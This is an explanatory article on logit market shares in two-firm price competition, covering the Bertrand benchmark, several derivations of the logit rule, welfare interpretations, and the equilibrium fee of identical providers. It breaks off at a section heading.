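# Logit market shares in two-firm price competition: how customers' sensitivity to price sets equilibrium fees

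## The model: two fees, logit market shares and profits

A logit duopoly is a market in which two providers compete on price and the cheaper one attracts more customers, but not all of them. Each provider sets a fee, and customers divide between the two according to a smooth formula called the logit rule (softmax in computer science). One number in the formula sets how sensitive customers are to a difference in fees. At one extreme of that number, customers ignore fees and split evenly. At the other, they all buy from the cheaper provider, as in the price competition that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described in 1883. The model shows what the two providers would charge between these extremes.

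Economists in industrial organisation, the field that studies how firms compete, have long used logit demand to analyse markets with differentiated products, such as cars and breakfast cereals. Logit demand is now also standard in tests of pricing software. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) used it to study learning algorithms that set prices, and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested language models in the same market in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*.

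### Players, fees and profits

Call the providers 1 and 2. Provider i pays a unit cost c_i for each customer it serves and posts a fee p_i. The difference, p_i − c_i, is its markup. If a fraction s_i of customers choose provider i, its profit is

π_i = (p_i − c_i) × s_i

This is profit in a market of size one. Morrow and Skerlos (2010) point out in *On the Existence of Bertrand-Nash Equilibrium Prices Under Logit Demand* that neither the number of customers nor a fixed cost affects which fee is most profitable, because the number of customers multiplies every possible profit by the same factor and a fixed cost lowers every possible profit by the same amount.

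The model depends on the providers choosing their fees at the same time and keeping them fixed while customers decide. It also depends on unit cost being constant and on each provider being able to serve every customer who chooses it. If one provider sold out, late customers would face a different choice from early ones, and a single share formula could not describe both.

A provider's best response is the fee that maximises its profit given the fee of the other. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of fees, p1* and p2*, in which each is a best response to the other. For provider 1 this means

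π_1(p1*, p2*) ≥ π_1(p1, p2*) for every fee p1 it could have charged,

and the same condition holds for provider 2 with the roles swapped. The definition rules out only gains that one provider could make by moving alone. Both might well earn more if both charged more, and the pair would still be an equilibrium.

### The Bertrand benchmark

Suppose first that every customer takes the better offer. If the two providers offer equal quality, the cheaper one gets the whole market, and equal fees split the market in half.

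If both providers have a unit cost of 1 and charge 3, each serves half the customers and earns 1. If provider 1 cuts its fee to 2.99, it serves everyone and earns 1.99. Provider 2 then earns nothing and has the same reason to charge less than 2.99. No pair of fees above cost is an equilibrium. When the fees are equal, either provider can nearly double its profit with a tiny cut, and when they differ, the more expensive provider can win the whole market by undercutting the other. Nor is it an equilibrium for one provider to charge its cost while the other charges more, because the cheaper one could raise its fee a little and keep every customer. The only equilibrium is for both to charge their cost. A provider that then raises its fee loses all its customers and still earns nothing, while one that cuts its fee serves everyone at a loss.

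Two identical firms are therefore enough to eliminate profit. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because it conflicts with what happens in most industries. The result still roughly holds when prices come in steps. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) study two sellers with no costs who choose from the prices 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. They prove that in every Nash equilibrium, including those in which sellers pick prices at random, both sellers charge 2/k or less.

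Baye and Morgan (1999), in *A folk theorem for one-shot Bertrand games*, showed that the paradox's zero-profit outcome is the unique equilibrium only if a monopolist's profit would be bounded. Otherwise, sellers who randomise over prices can sustain any positive, finite profit in equilibrium. The profit would be unbounded in a market where everyone must buy from one provider or the other, since a monopolist there could charge without limit. The benchmark of fees at cost therefore holds only if fees are capped, as with the maximum of 1 that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues impose, or if providers post definite fees instead of drawing them at random.

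### The logit share

Undercutting works because a cut of one cent moves half the market. The logit rule removes that jump. In a covered market, where every customer buys from one of the two, and with equal quality, provider 1's share is

s_1 = exp(−βp1) / [exp(−βp1) + exp(−βp2)] = 1 / [1 + exp(β(p1 − p2))]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(−βp1) gives the second form. The parameter β is the customers' sensitivity to fee differences. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for customers choosing among AI services and calls β the degree of rationality. However, several quite different accounts of individual choice lead to the formula.

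The odds that a customer chooses provider 1 over provider 2 are s_1/s_2 = exp(β(p2 − p1)), so each extra unit of fee advantage multiplies the odds in a provider's favour by exp(β). For a fee gap of 1, the customers divide as follows.

| β | Cheaper provider's share | Dearer provider's share | Odds for the cheaper provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.6 to 1 |
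| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 148 to 1 |

At β = 0 fees have no effect on market shares, and as β grows without limit the shares approach those of the Bertrand rule. The shares depend only on the product of β and the fee gap, so the table also covers other gaps. For example, customers with β = 1 and a gap of 2 split 0.88 to 0.12, as do customers with β = 2 and a gap of 1.

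Because the formula contains only the difference p1 − p2, adding the same amount to both fees leaves the market shares unchanged. Fees of 2 and 3 produce the same shares as fees of 102 and 103. Morrow and Skerlos consider this unacceptable in a realistic market model, since people surely care about the absolute price as well as the relative one. The objection is weaker for a service that customers cannot do without, or when fees are well below what the service is worth to them. In other cases, the model must allow customers to buy from neither firm.

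Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, write the logit duopoly with such an exit, an outside option of quality a_0 that stands for buying from neither. If provider i's service has quality a_i, measured in money, the share becomes

s_i = exp(β(a_i − p_i)) / [exp(β(a_1 − p1)) + exp(β(a_2 − p2)) + exp(βa_0)]

Nisan and Zerah give both producers the same quality; separate values a_1 and a_2 make room for a better and a worse provider. What a customer weighs is quality minus fee, so a service worth 1 more can cost 1 more and hold the same share. Setting a_0 to minus infinity makes the last term vanish and brings back the covered market. In that case, only the difference between the two providers' values counts:

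s_1 = 1 / [1 + exp(β((p1 − p2) − (a_1 − a_2)))]

Customers' option to buy nothing can sharply reduce both providers' market shares, as an example with the parameter values of Calvano and colleagues shows. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) carries these values over to a market of four language models. Both qualities are 2, the outside option is worth 0, and β is 4. If two providers both charge 1.50, each serves 47% of customers and 6% buy nothing. At 2.00, each serves a third and a third buy nothing. At 2.50, each serves 11% and 79% buy nothing. In a covered market, where every customer buys, each provider would have kept half the customers at all three fees.

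### How shares respond to a fee

How many customers does a provider lose when it raises its fee slightly? Write x for β(p1 − p2), so that s_1 = 1/(1 + exp(x)). Differentiating with respect to p1 gives

ds_1/dp1 = −β × exp(x) / (1 + exp(x))²

One factor of 1/(1 + exp(x)) is s_1, and the remaining exp(x)/(1 + exp(x)) is 1 − s_1, the share of the rival. Hence

ds_1/dp1 = −β s_1(1 − s_1)

The slope is proportional to β and to the product of the two shares. That product peaks at one quarter, when the market is evenly split, and shrinks towards zero as either provider comes to dominate. With β = 2 and equal shares, raising a provider's fee by 0.01 lowers its share by half a percentage point. The same rise lowers the share of a provider with 88% of the market by only about a fifth of a point, because fewer customers are close enough to indifferent to switch.

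The own-price slope keeps this form when there is an outside option, but departing customers can now either switch to provider 2 or buy nothing. The lecture notes *Discrete-Choice Models of Demand* give the cross slope as the price coefficient times the product of the two shares, so provider 2 gains β s_1 s_2 per unit increase in p1. The outside option gains β s_1 s_0, where s_0 is the fraction who buy nothing. Departing customers therefore split between the two alternatives in proportion to their shares. The notes describe this as unrealistic when some alternatives are much closer substitutes than others.

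The slope also determines the best response. A small fee rise earns provider 1 a little more from each customer who stays, a gain of s_1 per unit of fee. It also drives some customers away, at a loss of (p1 − c_1) × β s_1(1 − s_1). Take a covered market with β = 1, a unit cost of 1 and a rival charging 2:

| Own fee | Share | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.50 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
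| 3.00 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 3.50 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

Profit peaks at a fee of about 2.57, where the gain and the loss are equal. Under the Bertrand rule, the provider would charge just below 2. Here it earns more by charging more than its rival and accepting a smaller share, because a higher fee drives away only some of its customers. No elementary formula gives the optimal fee, since the fee enters the condition both as a multiplier and inside an exponential. *Solving Share Equations in Logit Models Using the LambertW Function* (Aravindakshan and Ratchford, 2011) gives a closed form using the Lambert W function, the inverse of w × exp(w).

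Economists often prefer to express the response in percentages. The own-price elasticity is the percentage change in a provider's share when its fee rises by 1%. Multiplying the slope by p_1/s_1 gives

elasticity = −β p_1(1 − s_1)

With β = 2, a fee of 3 and half the market, the elasticity is −3, so a 1% rise in the fee, or 0.03, reduces the share from 50% to about 48.5%. Demand is elastic when the elasticity is below −1, meaning that the share falls proportionally more than the fee rises. A larger provider faces less elastic demand at the same fee because the elasticity is proportional to the rival's share, which is smaller.

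The elasticity also depends on the fee level. Fees of 2 and 3 produce the same shares as fees of 102 and 103, but demand is far more elastic at the higher fees because 1% of 102 is a much larger sum than 1% of 2. Leaving out the factor p_1 gives the semi-elasticity, −β(1 − s_1), which *Demand Curvature and Pass-Through in Multiproduct Oligopoly* (2026) uses. The semi-elasticity is the proportional change in firm 1's customers per unit increase in its fee, and it depends on fees only through the share.

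Elasticities estimated from sales data can be quite unstable. In *Demand Estimation for Rationally Inattentive Consumers* (2026), the average elasticity from a plain logit model moved from −0.49 (inelastic demand) to −1.53 (elastic demand) when the estimation used a different set of weeks.

### Notation and units

The inverse of β is the temperature, μ = 1/β, which is measured in units of money. A higher temperature means noisier choice. Multiplying by β is the same as dividing by μ, but notation varies, and the same letter can mean price sensitivity in one paper and temperature in another.

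The letter μ causes the most confusion. Fish and colleagues divide by it, as does *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), so a small μ means sensitive customers. Nisan and Zerah multiply by it, as do the Transport and Mobility Laboratory's slides, *Multinomial logit*, so a small μ means indifferent customers. The letter τ is almost as confusing. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues call their τ a temperature but multiply prices by it, which makes it β. In *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026), a τ close to zero reproduces the choice of the best offer, which makes it μ. Some authors write λ, again for either quantity. Even β has more than one meaning. *Multi-Dimensional Pass-Through and Welfare Measures under Imperfect Competition* (2017) uses it for responsiveness to price, whereas Fish and colleagues use it to scale the number of units sold. A reliable check is to let the parameter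 grow very large. If all customers then choose the best offer, it is β, and if they split evenly, it is μ.

The value of β also depends on the currency. An exponent has to be a pure number, so if fees are in euros, β must be measured per euro. A β of 2 per euro is the same as 0.02 per euro cent, and either way a gap of one euro gives the cheaper provider a share of 0.88. The billing period matters in the same way, since restating monthly fees as annual ones multiplies every gap by 12 and divides β by 12.

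Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices and costs in their experiments by 1, 3.2 or 10. They had no reason to assume that language models would behave the same at every scale, but the scaling leaves the economics of the market unchanged. A β of 5 is therefore high or low only relative to a sum of money, such as the unit cost or a typical gap between the two fees.

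## Where logit shares come from and what the rationality parameter measures

Economists, psychologists and statisticians have reached the logit formula from different starting points. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect about two dozen arguments for its two-option form, which statisticians use to rate chess players and sports teams. Five routes matter most for price competition. With β = 1 and fees of 2 and 3, all five give the cheaper provider 73% of customers, but they differ in what β measures and therefore in whether the other 27% are making a mistake.

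### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a rule about how choices from a long list relate to choices from a shorter one. Let T be the full list of offers and S a part of it. Write P_T(i) for the probability that a customer facing T chooses offer i, and P_T(S) for the probability that the choice falls somewhere in S. The axiom is

P_T(i) = P_T(S) × P_S(i) for every offer i in S

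In other words, customers who first narrow the list to S and then choose from S end up with each offer as often as customers who choose from T directly. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, pair the axiom with a second condition, that every offer has some chance against any other. P_T(S) is then positive, and we can divide by it. Since P_T(S) is the sum of the probabilities of the offers in S, a choice between offers 1 and 2 gives

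s_1 = P_T(1) / [P_T(1) + P_T(2)] = w_1 / (w_1 + w_2)

where the weight w_i is just P_T(i). Any positive weight equals exp(v_i) for some number v_i, so writing the weights as exponentials adds no assumption.

The axiom does not determine how an offer's weight depends on its fee, so we also assume that raising both fees by the same amount leaves the shares unchanged. The ratio w(p + t)/w(p), which we call g(t), must then be the same at every fee p. Raising a fee by s and then by t must have the same effect as raising it by s + t, so g(s + t) = g(s) × g(t). The only continuous functions with this property are exponentials, so g(t) = exp(−βt), with β positive if higher fees deter customers. Hence w(p) = w(0) × exp(−βp), and w(0) cancels from the share.

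In this derivation β is the rate at which an offer's weight falls as its fee rises, so it summarises customers' behaviour without explaining it. The weights have a testable consequence, which Hamilton and colleagues call the transitivity of odds. The odds of choosing a fee of 2 over a fee of 4 must equal the odds of choosing 2 over 3 multiplied by the odds of choosing 3 over 4.

### Random utility

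The second route assumes that every customer takes the better offer, but that "better" includes a personal element. A customer's utility from provider i, in money, is

U_i = a − p_i + με_i

where a is the common quality and ε_i is a separate random draw for each customer and provider. The economist Daniel McFadden made this model a standard tool of demand analysis in the 1970s. It produces logit shares if ε_i follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

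Write d for β(p2 − p1). The customer chooses provider 1 when ε_2 is less than ε_1 + d. If ε_1 equals x, the probability of this is exp(−exp(−x − d)). Averaging over all values of x, with the Gumbel density exp(−x) × exp(−exp(−x)), gives

s_1 = ∫ exp(−x) × exp(−exp(−x)) × exp(−exp(−x − d)) dx

Now substitute z = exp(−x), which runs from 0 to infinity:

s_1 = ∫ exp(−z(1 + exp(−d))) dz = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(p1 − p2)))

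Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits this result to two fellow psychologists, Holman and Marley.

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, say that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why tastes should follow a Gumbel distribution. Hamilton and colleagues report a suggestion from 1967 that if a sensation is the strongest of many small stimuli, its distribution tends towards the Gumbel for several common kinds of stimulus. Taking the average of the stimuli instead gives a distribution that tends towards the normal, which leads to a rival model called probit.

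For two providers, it hardly matters whether the noise is Gumbel or normal. With a suitable spread, normal noise gives shares within one percentage point of the logit shares at every fee gap. Yellott also proved that the Gumbel is not the only distribution that gives exact logit shares in choices between pairs. Only the difference ε_1 − ε_2 affects these choices, and more than one noise distribution gives that difference a logistic distribution. Requiring logit shares in choices among three options does single out the Gumbel.

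If the noise represents taste, β measures how similar customers' tastes are. The difference between a customer's personal valuations of the two providers has a standard deviation of about 1.8/β across customers. At β = 1 that is 1.8 units of money. At β = 10 it is 0.18, so most customers regard the two providers as nearly interchangeable.

The same algebra describes customers who value both services equally but misjudge them. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret the noise this way, attributing the mistakes to limited time. In their model, customers with no time choose by initial bias alone, and their mistakes shrink as they get more time until, with unlimited time, they always find the best offer. β then measures how accurately customers choose, which depends on the situation as much as on the customer. A logit rule can also describe sellers who make mistakes in setting their fees, with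 a separate precision parameter λ.

### A race between providers

Suppose instead that a customer takes the first offer to arrive, perhaps the first to come to mind or turn up in a search. Provider i's offer arrives at a constant hazard rate h_i = exp(−βp_i), the probability per unit of time that it arrives now, given that it hasn't arrived yet. Cheaper providers' offers therefore tend to arrive sooner.

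The probability that provider i has not arrived by time t is exp(−h_i t). For provider 1 to win at time t, it must arrive then and provider 2 must still be missing. Adding up over all times gives

P(1 first) = ∫ h_1 exp(−h_1 t) × exp(−h_2 t) dt = h_1 / (h_1 + h_2)

Inserting the two hazard rates gives the logit share. With β = 1 and fees of 2 and 3, the hazard rates are 0.135 and 0.050, so the cheaper provider wins 73% of races.

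The rates need not be constant. Suppose customers search harder at some times than at others, so that provider i's hazard rate is h(t) × exp(−βp_i), with the same h(t) for both providers. If we measure time on a clock that runs fast when h(t) is high and slowly when it is low, both hazard rates become constant. Changing the clock does not change who arrives first, so the shares stay the same. Statisticians call such hazard rates proportional. In 1993 the psychologist Claus Bundesen showed that when options race independently, proportional hazards produce choices that obey Luce's axiom.

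The race is also closely related to the Gumbel model. An exponential waiting time with hazard rate h_i equals Y_i/h_i, where Y_i is an exponential variable with a mean of 1. Taking logs and changing the sign gives

−log(waiting time) = −βp_i − log Y_i

As Yellott notes, −log Y_i has a Gumbel distribution. The first provider to arrive is therefore the one with the highest random utility, measured in units of μ. *Choice Probability Generating Functions* (Fosgerau, McFadden and Bierlaire, 2012) extends this correspondence between utilities and waiting times well beyond logit.

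The result depends on customers choosing as soon as one signal arrives. In *A Poisson Count Race as a Generative Bridge Between Logit and Probit*, Popov studies customers who wait until one option has produced a set number of signals. When that threshold is one, the shares are exactly logit. If the hazard rates stay as above but customers wait for two signals from the same provider, the cheaper provider's share rises from 73% to 82%, and with three signals it is 88%. Waiting longer makes customers more accurate and changes the shape of the noise. Popov shows that the shares approach those of probit as the threshold rises, if the noise is rescaled to keep its size constant.

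In a race, β measures how strongly fees affect arrival rates. A fee advantage of 1 multiplies a provider's arrival rate by exp(β). The overall level of these rates affects how long customers take to decide, but not the providers' shares.

### Switching

Many customers already have a provider and must decide whether to leave. Suppose they leave provider i for its rival at the rate k × exp(βp_i), where k sets the general pace of switching. Provider 1's share then changes at the rate

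ds_1/dt = k exp(βp2) × s_2 − k exp(βp1) × s_1

In the long run, arrivals and departures balance, so this rate is zero. Rearranging gives the logit odds, s_1/s_2 = exp(β(p2 − p1)). The pace k cancels, so β measures only how strongly a higher fee speeds up departures.

Hamilton and colleagues describe a similar process for two teams trading the lead in a match, except that the rate of leaving one state depends on the strength of the other. In a market, this would mean that customers leave provider 1 at a rate of exp(−βp2), which is higher when the rival's fee is lower. The flows balance at the same shares, so we cannot tell from long-run shares whether customers leave because their provider's fee is high or because the rival's is low. *Pairwise Choice Markov Chains* (2016) extends the idea to more than two options by defining choice probabilities as the long-run shares of a switching process,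 with logit as a special case.

The pace still matters before the market settles. Take β = 1, fees of 2 and 3, and k = 0.01 per month. The cheaper provider loses customers at a rate of about 7% a month and the more expensive one at about 20%. If the market starts from an even split, the cheaper provider's share moves halfway to its final value of 73% in 2.5 months. With k = 0.001 this takes 25 months, but the final share is the same. Until customers have adjusted, a fee cut wins fewer of them than the logit formula implies, which changes the fees that providers want to set.

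### Costly attention

The fifth route starts from customers who do not know exactly what each provider charges and must decide how much effort to put into finding out. Economists call this approach rational inattention. Christopher Sims introduced it, and Matějka and McKay showed that it leads to logit choice.

A small case contains the main step. One provider charges 2 and the other 3, and the customer considers either equally likely to be the cheap one. By investigating, the customer can raise the probability q of choosing the cheaper provider above one half. The cost depends on how much uncertainty this removes, measured by entropy:

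H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

A pure guess has an entropy of log 2 and certainty has an entropy of zero. If a unit of information costs μ, reaching accuracy q costs μ(log 2 − H(q)). Each increase in q saves the fee gap of 1 more often, so the customer maximises

q × 1 − μ(log 2 − H(q))

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 = μ log(q/(1 − q)), so q = 1/(1 + exp(−1/μ)). This is the logit share for a fee gap of 1, with β = 1/μ.

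At μ = 1 the customer chooses the cheaper provider 73% of the time. The information costs 0.11 and lowers the expected fee from 2.50 to 2.27. Certainty would save 0.50 but cost 0.69, so the customer does better to remain partly uninformed. Matějka and McKay acknowledge that their results depend on the entropy formula. They justify it by supposing that customers learn by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed cost each. The expected number of questions is proportional to the entropy removed, so the expected cost is too.

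Their general theorem covers any number of offers and any beliefs. Let v_i be the true value of offer i, here a − p_i, and let q_i be the probability of choosing it averaged over all the situations the customer thinks possible. For each situation, the best probability P_i of choosing offer i satisfies

v_i − m + μ(log q_i − log P_i) = 0

where m is the same for every offer and makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for P_i gives q_i × exp((v_i − m)/μ). Dividing by the sum over all offers removes m, and with two providers

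s_1 = q_1 exp(−βp1) / [q_1 exp(−βp1) + q_2 exp(−βp2)]

If customers cannot tell the providers apart beforehand, the weights are equal and the shares follow the plain logit formula. Otherwise, prior beliefs also affect the choice. Suppose provider 1 is a well-known firm with a weight of 0.8, against 0.2 for its rival. With β = 1, it attracts 60% of customers when it charges 3 and the rival charges 2. The weights have the same effect on shares as a quality advantage of μ log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, even if the services are identical.

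The weights depend on customers' beliefs and the cost of information, so an analyst cannot hold them fixed when those change. If customers know in advance that one offer is worse in every situation, its weight is zero and nobody buys it. The logit formula therefore describes how customers respond to fees they are unsure about. If a provider becomes known for high fees, its weight falls, which complicates the equilibrium when buyers are inattentive.

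Here β measures how easily customers can get information. A clear comparison table would raise β even if customers' tastes didn't change. Higher stakes also make customers choose more carefully. Matějka and McKay note that doubling every payoff has the same effect on choices as halving the cost of information.

### What share data cannot settle

Suppose 731 of 1,000 customers choose a provider that charges 2 over one that charges 3. If the noise in their choices is taste, the other 269 value the more expensive provider by at least 1 more than its rival. If the noise is error, none of them value it that much more, and they may have chosen it because comparing fees took too much effort, because they found it first, or because they had not yet switched.

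Observing more pairs of fees does not help. In each account, the share is the same function of the two fees and β. Any set of observed shares is therefore equally probable under all five, and no statistical test of fit can choose between them. (The attention account needs equal weights for this, and the switching account needs a market that has settled.)

Repeat choices can help distinguish stable tastes from random errors. If tastes are stable, the same 269 customers will choose the more expensive provider again next month, whereas if each customer makes a new error each time, only 61% will choose the same provider twice. This evidence is not conclusive, because tastes can vary from day to day and misunderstandings can last for years. Experiments are more informative. Giving customers more time or a clearer list of fees should move them towards the cheaper provider if they are confused or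 inattentive, but should have little effect if they already know what they want. Dates of arrival and departure would help identify a race or a switching process.

### Is the dearer choice a mistake?

Whether customers benefit from having the more expensive provider depends on how β is interpreted. Suppose β is still 1, the fees are still 2 and 3, and a regulator could close the more expensive provider while holding the other's fee at 2.

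If the noise is taste, each customer receives the utility of whichever offer suits them better. Up to a constant that does not depend on fees, the average is the log-sum:

a + μ log[exp(−βp1) + exp(−βp2)]

Fosgerau and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the choice probabilities are the derivatives of expected maximum utility. For logit, a small rise in p1 lowers the log-sum by s_1 times the rise. At fees of 2 and 3, the log-sum is a − 1.69. Customers are as well off as if there were only one provider and it charged 1.69, less than either fee, because they can choose the service that suits them. If the more expensive provider closes, the log-sum falls to a − 2, an average loss of 0.31 per customer. The loss falls entirely on the 27% who had chosen that provider, who had paid 1 more for a service they valued, on average, by about 2.17 more.

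If the noise is error, the two services are worth the same and only the fee paid matters. The average fee is 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 3 = 2.27, so closing the more expensive provider saves customers 0.27 each on average.

Costly attention gives a third answer. Customers pay an average fee of 2.27 and bear an information cost of 0.11, for a total of 2.38. Matějka and McKay's formula for the customer's net payoff gives the same figure because it multiplies each exponential in the log-sum by its prior weight. With only one provider left, customers have nothing to investigate, so they bear no information cost.

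| Source of noise | Cost with both providers | Cost with only the cheaper one | Effect of closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 1.69 | 2.00 | loss of 0.31 |
| Error | 2.27 | 2.00 | gain of 0.27 |
| Information cost | 2.38 | 2.00 | gain of 0.38 |

All three rows describe the same purchases. The race and switching accounts have no rows of their own because they specify when customers act but not what the services are worth to them.

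The two interpretations can also disagree about whether a fee change helps customers. If the more expensive provider raises its fee from 3 to 5, the log-sum falls from a − 1.69 to a − 1.95, so customers with genuine tastes are worse off. Customers who choose by mistake are better off, because the larger gap is easier to notice. The more expensive provider's share falls from 27% to 5%, and the average fee paid drops from 2.27 to 2.14.

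Treating error as taste can produce very large estimates of the benefits of choice. When both providers charge the same fee, having the second one adds μ log 2, or 0.69/β, to the log-sum measure of each customer's benefit. With β = 0.1 this is 6.9, more than three times a fee of 2. If β is low because customers cannot understand the fees, this figure reflects their confusion rather than a taste for variety.

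### Absolute and proportional fee gaps

Because logit shares depend only on the fee gap, the cheaper provider gets 73% of customers at β = 1 whether the fees are 2 and 3 or 2,000 and 2,001. The first gap is 50% of the lower fee and the second is 0.05%, so the same customers would be unlikely to respond equally to both.

An alternative is to make shares proportional to a power of the fee:

s_1 = p1^(−γ) / [p1^(−γ) + p2^(−γ)]

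Now the shares depend only on the ratio of the fees. The formula still satisfies Luce's axiom, with weights of p^(−γ). It also follows from a model in which customers misjudge each fee by a random percentage and buy the offer that seems cheaper. The calculation by Hamilton and colleagues gives exactly these shares if the perceived fee has a Weibull distribution whose scale is proportional to the true fee. With γ = 2.47, the shares at fees of 2 and 3 match those from the additive form.

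| Fees | Cheaper provider's share, additive form with β = 1 | Cheaper provider's share, power form with γ = 2.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 20 and 21 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 2,000 and 2,001 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 and 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The better form depends on where the noise comes from. If checking fees takes a fixed amount of effort, a saving of 1 justifies the same effort at any fee level, which favours the additive form. If customers misjudge fees in percentage terms, the power form is more natural. If the noise comes from differences in taste, the main problem with the additive form is the assumption that β stays the same at every fee level. At β = 1, customers' relative valuations of two services costing 2,000 would typically differ by less than 2, which is implausibly little. With a β of about 0.0012, the additive form would respond to small fee changes around 2,000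 as the power form does. The additive form is therefore reasonable when fees stay within a narrow range and β comes from data in that range, but using the same β for a cheap service and an expensive one is risky.

The two forms also imply different pricing. Under the power form, provider 1's share falls by γs_1(1 − s_1)/p1 per unit of fee. Setting the derivative of its profit to zero gives

p1 = γ(1 − s_1)(p1 − c)

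Identical providers split a covered market evenly, so s_1 = 1/2, and solving for the fee gives

p = cγ / (γ − 2)

Both providers charge 5.3 times their unit cost when γ = 2.47, twice their unit cost when γ = 4, and 1.25 times when γ = 10. The formula requires γ to exceed 2. When the market is evenly split, a provider that raises its fee by 1 per cent loses about γ/2 per cent of its customers. If γ is 2 or less, this loss is always too small to make a further rise unprofitable, so no pair of equal fees is an equilibrium.

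For any given γ above 2, the markup under the power form is a fixed percentage of unit cost, so the fee doubles when cost doubles and approaches zero as cost does. The power form therefore poorly describes a profitable service that costs almost nothing to supply. Anderson and de Palma (1989), in *The Logit as a Model of Product Differentiation*, nevertheless found that logit's predictions are very similar to those of the constant-elasticity (CES) model, a standard demand model built on powers of price.

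### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Luce's axiom implies that the odds between two offers do not depend on which other offers are available, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Gérard Debreu objected to it in 1960 with an argument now known as the red-bus, blue-bus problem. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between a train and a red bus and takes each half the time. The operator then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one. Since the odds between the train and the red bus must remain even, and the two buses are equally attractive, logit gives each of the three options a third. But the new bus differs only in colour, which is no reason to take the train less often, so a more sensible split would be one half for the train and a quarter for each bus.

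A provider could exploit the same flaw in a logit market. If two providers charge equal fees and one lists its service again under a second brand, the model raises that provider's combined share from one half to two thirds.

Rational inattention avoids this result if customers know beforehand that two offers are duplicates. Matějka and McKay prove that customers then treat the two as one, so adding the second brand doesn't raise their combined share. Under rational inattention, adding an option can also raise the share of an existing one, which is impossible in any random-utility model. Suppose a safe offer is worth 1/2, while a risky one is worth 1 in good conditions and 0 in bad ones. If bad conditions are likely enough, customers buy the safe offer without investigating. If a third offer then brings a large gain in bad conditions and an equally large loss in good ones, customers have enough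 at stake to investigate. Those who learn that conditions are good may buy the risky offer they had previously ignored.

None of this arises with two providers and no outside option, because customers who leave one provider can only go to the other. Independence restricts how the odds change when the list of offers changes, and here the list is fixed. Any objection to logit in such a market must therefore concern how shares respond to fees, such as their dependence on the absolute difference between fees.

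With an outside option, independence determines how many customers stop buying when a provider closes. In the earlier example with β = 4, two providers that charge 1.50 each serve 47% of customers, and 6% buy nothing. If provider 2 closes and provider 1 keeps its fee, the odds between provider 1 and buying nothing must stay at 7.4 to 1. Provider 1's share rises to 88%, and 12% now buy nothing. About one in eight of provider 2's former customers would therefore give up the service, even if provider 1 offered nearly the same service at the same fee.

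## The equilibrium fee of two identical providers

Suppose both providers have the same unit cost c and offer the same quality. Provider i's profit is (p_i − c) × s_i, and its share falls by βs_i(1 − s_i) per unit of fee, so

dπ_i/dp_i = s_i − (p_i − c) × βs_i(1 − s_i) = s_i × [1 − β(p_i − c)(1 − s_i)]

Setting this to zero gives the first-order condition

p_i − c = 1 / [β(1 − s_i)]

The fee that satisfies this condition maximizes the provider's profit. As a provider raises its fee from cost, its markup and its rival's share both grow, so the term in square brackets falls steadily from 1. Profit rises until that term reaches zero and falls after that.

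In a covered market, identical providers that charge the same fee each serve half the customers. Putting s = 1/2 into the condition gives

p* = c + 2/β

and each provider earns 2/β × 1/2 = 1/β. No other pair of fees, equal or unequal, is an equilibrium.

Perloff and Salop (1985), in *Equilibrium with Product Differentiation*, derived the equilibrium fee for a general distribution of tastes, and the logit result is a special case. Anderson and de Palma (1985), in *Market Equilibrium and Optimal Product Diversity*, applied logit demand to oligopoly. Nisan and Zerah state the duopoly formula explicitly.

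With β = 1 and a unit cost of 1, each provider charges 3 and earns 1. If one charges 3, the other has the following options.

| Own fee | Share | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2.50 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| 3.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3.50 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 4.00 | 0.27 | 0.81 |

Each provider would earn 1.50 if both charged 4. But a provider whose rival charges 4 does best to charge 3.56, which raises its profit to 1.56 and cuts its rival's to 1.17. This gain is small compared with the Bertrand market, where undercutting nearly doubles a provider's profit, but it rules out 4 as an equilibrium fee.

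### Why the markup is 2/β

By the first-order condition, a provider's markup is the inverse of the rate at which it loses customers as it raises its fee. With market share s, it loses a fraction β(1 − s) of its customers per unit of fee. A provider with a tiny share would lose them at a rate of nearly β, so its markup would be about 1/β. A provider with half the market loses them at half that rate, so its markup is twice as large, 2/β. The factor of 2 comes from there being only two providers, and the markup is proportional to μ = 1/β.

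Unit cost has no effect on the markup. If a tax or a more expensive input adds 0.50 to both providers' costs, both fees rise by 0.50 and profits stay the same, because no customer can leave the market. Under the power form of demand discussed earlier, the markup is a percentage of cost, so the same increase would raise the markup.

β affects the equilibrium fee but not the equilibrium shares. Two identical providers split the market evenly whether β is 0.1 or 10, so an observer can't infer customers' price sensitivity from the shares alone.

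### Very sensitive and very insensitive customers

With a unit cost of 1, the formula gives these outcomes:

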